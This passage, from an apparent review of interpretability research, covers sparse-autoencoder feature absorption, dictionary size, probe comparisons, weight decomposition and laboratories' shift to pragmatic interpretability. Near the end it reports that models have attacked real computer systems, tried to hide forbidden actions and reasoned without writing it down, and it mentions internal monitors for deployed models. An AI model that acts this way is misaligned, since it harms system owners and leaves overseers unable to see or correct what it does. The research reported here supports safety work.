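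The penalty can also cause a feature's unit to stay off on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short", and both are active with value 1 when the model reads "short". An autoencoder with a unit for each direction reconstructs the activation exactly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If it instead leaves the "starts with S" unit off and uses a single unit that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2, the reconstruction is still exact and the penalty falls to about 1.41.

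Training therefore tends to produce an "S" unit that responds to "sun" and "seven" but not to "short". David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption. They found it in autoencoders trained on language models by testing whether units that seemed to detect a word's first letter worked for every word. Absorption is hard to notice because the unit's strongest examples all fit its description, and the reconstruction doesn't reveal it either. Using such a unit as a detector could miss cases that a direct test of the activations would catch.

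In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size by adding units from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others mainly repeated information it already contained in another form. The researchers also trained a second sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's directions to see whether they had simpler parts. A unit for "Einstein", for example, broke down into parts related to scientists, Germany and fame. Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, large ones contained units that could be broken down further, and no size in between was clearly correct.

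This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique list of features. Such a list may still exist, because the method could be at fault. One could also accept several levels of description, as a map can show either countries or cities, and choose the dictionary size to suit the question.

### Tests of usefulness

Researchers have no correct list of features to compare against, so they have turned to practical tests. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not found in the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which work directly on the activations and need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

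Another group tested probes in settings where they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage, such as when labeled examples are scarce or some labels are wrong. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

These results count against the dictionaries more than against linear representations. A linear probe can detect harmful intent only if some direction in the activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe's success therefore supports the weak hypothesis.

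A more basic problem concerns the scores researchers use to judge dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The team then trained autoencoders on real activations but kept the directions close to their random starting points. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, such as how well a description in words predicts when a feature is active, or whether editing a feature changes the output.

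This weakens the evidence for trained dictionaries, though it does not make them useless. If nearly random directions score almost as well, a high score cannot show that a dictionary has found the features the network uses. Researchers would need to report how much a trained dictionary improves on a random one.

Defenders point out that an incomplete method can still help. Neel Nanda, replying to Bushnaq's estimate in 2024, guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their poor reconstructions. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features are useful in particular settings, including monitoring for a concept and steering a model's behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Sparse autoencoders are most useful for exploration because, unlike linear probes, which need labeled examples, they can suggest concepts that nobody had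 thought to label, such as the circles in GPT-2.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Some researchers concluded that they should take apart a network's weights rather than its activations, because the weights determine what the network does. They try to split the weights into pieces that each carry out one part of the computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the pieces add up to the original weights, that as few of them as possible matter for any one input, and that each be simple.

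The toy model of superposition is a convenient test. With five features in two dimensions, the method should find five matrices, each with one feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅

If only feature 3 is active, removing the four pieces other than P₃ doesn't change the network's output. Braun and colleagues recovered these pieces even though the five directions overlap.

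This approach avoids some of the problems with sparse autoencoders. Because the pieces must add up to the actual weights, no part of the network is lost to reconstruction error. It also does not assume that a feature is a single direction in the activations. If a network processes all seven days of the week with the same weights, those weights can form one component, whereas an activation dictionary might contain seven features.

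Weight decomposition still assumes sparsity, because the method is meant to split a network's weights into pieces, most of which are unnecessary on any given input. It is also hard to scale. Even in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, the supposedly unimportant pieces were not always safe to remove.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

A more radical objection is that networks never needed untangling. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata helped find one of the original examples in 2019, a car detector in an image network that seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from that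 combination.

The essay attributes most unreadable neurons in that network, InceptionV1, to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

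Many of the roles that seemed unrelated had a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses were an arbitrary mixture.

Other evidence suggests that only a few neurons matter at a time. In another Goodfire study, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9% (reported by testingthewaters, 2026, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

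If these findings hold up, they remove one of the main reasons for using sparse autoencoders on MLP layers. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one defines a single role and how many weak activations one ignores. The findings are also weak evidence about the residual stream, where the neurons' outputs would have to share directions even if every neuron had one clear role.

### The laboratories change their priorities

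The two largest groups behind this research have since moved away from trying to decompose whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and testing progress empirically. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of that year, when it was mainly trying to improve scores of doubtful value.

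Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. As of December 3, 2026, the team prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the shortcomings of sparse autoencoders. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without explaining its steps. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior.

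The new priorities do not require a complete list of features. Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses them in monitors for its deployed models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts in a model's intermediate layers. An improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 still uses one linear map per layer. It still assumes that concepts are linearly readable but does not need a dictionary of sparse features.
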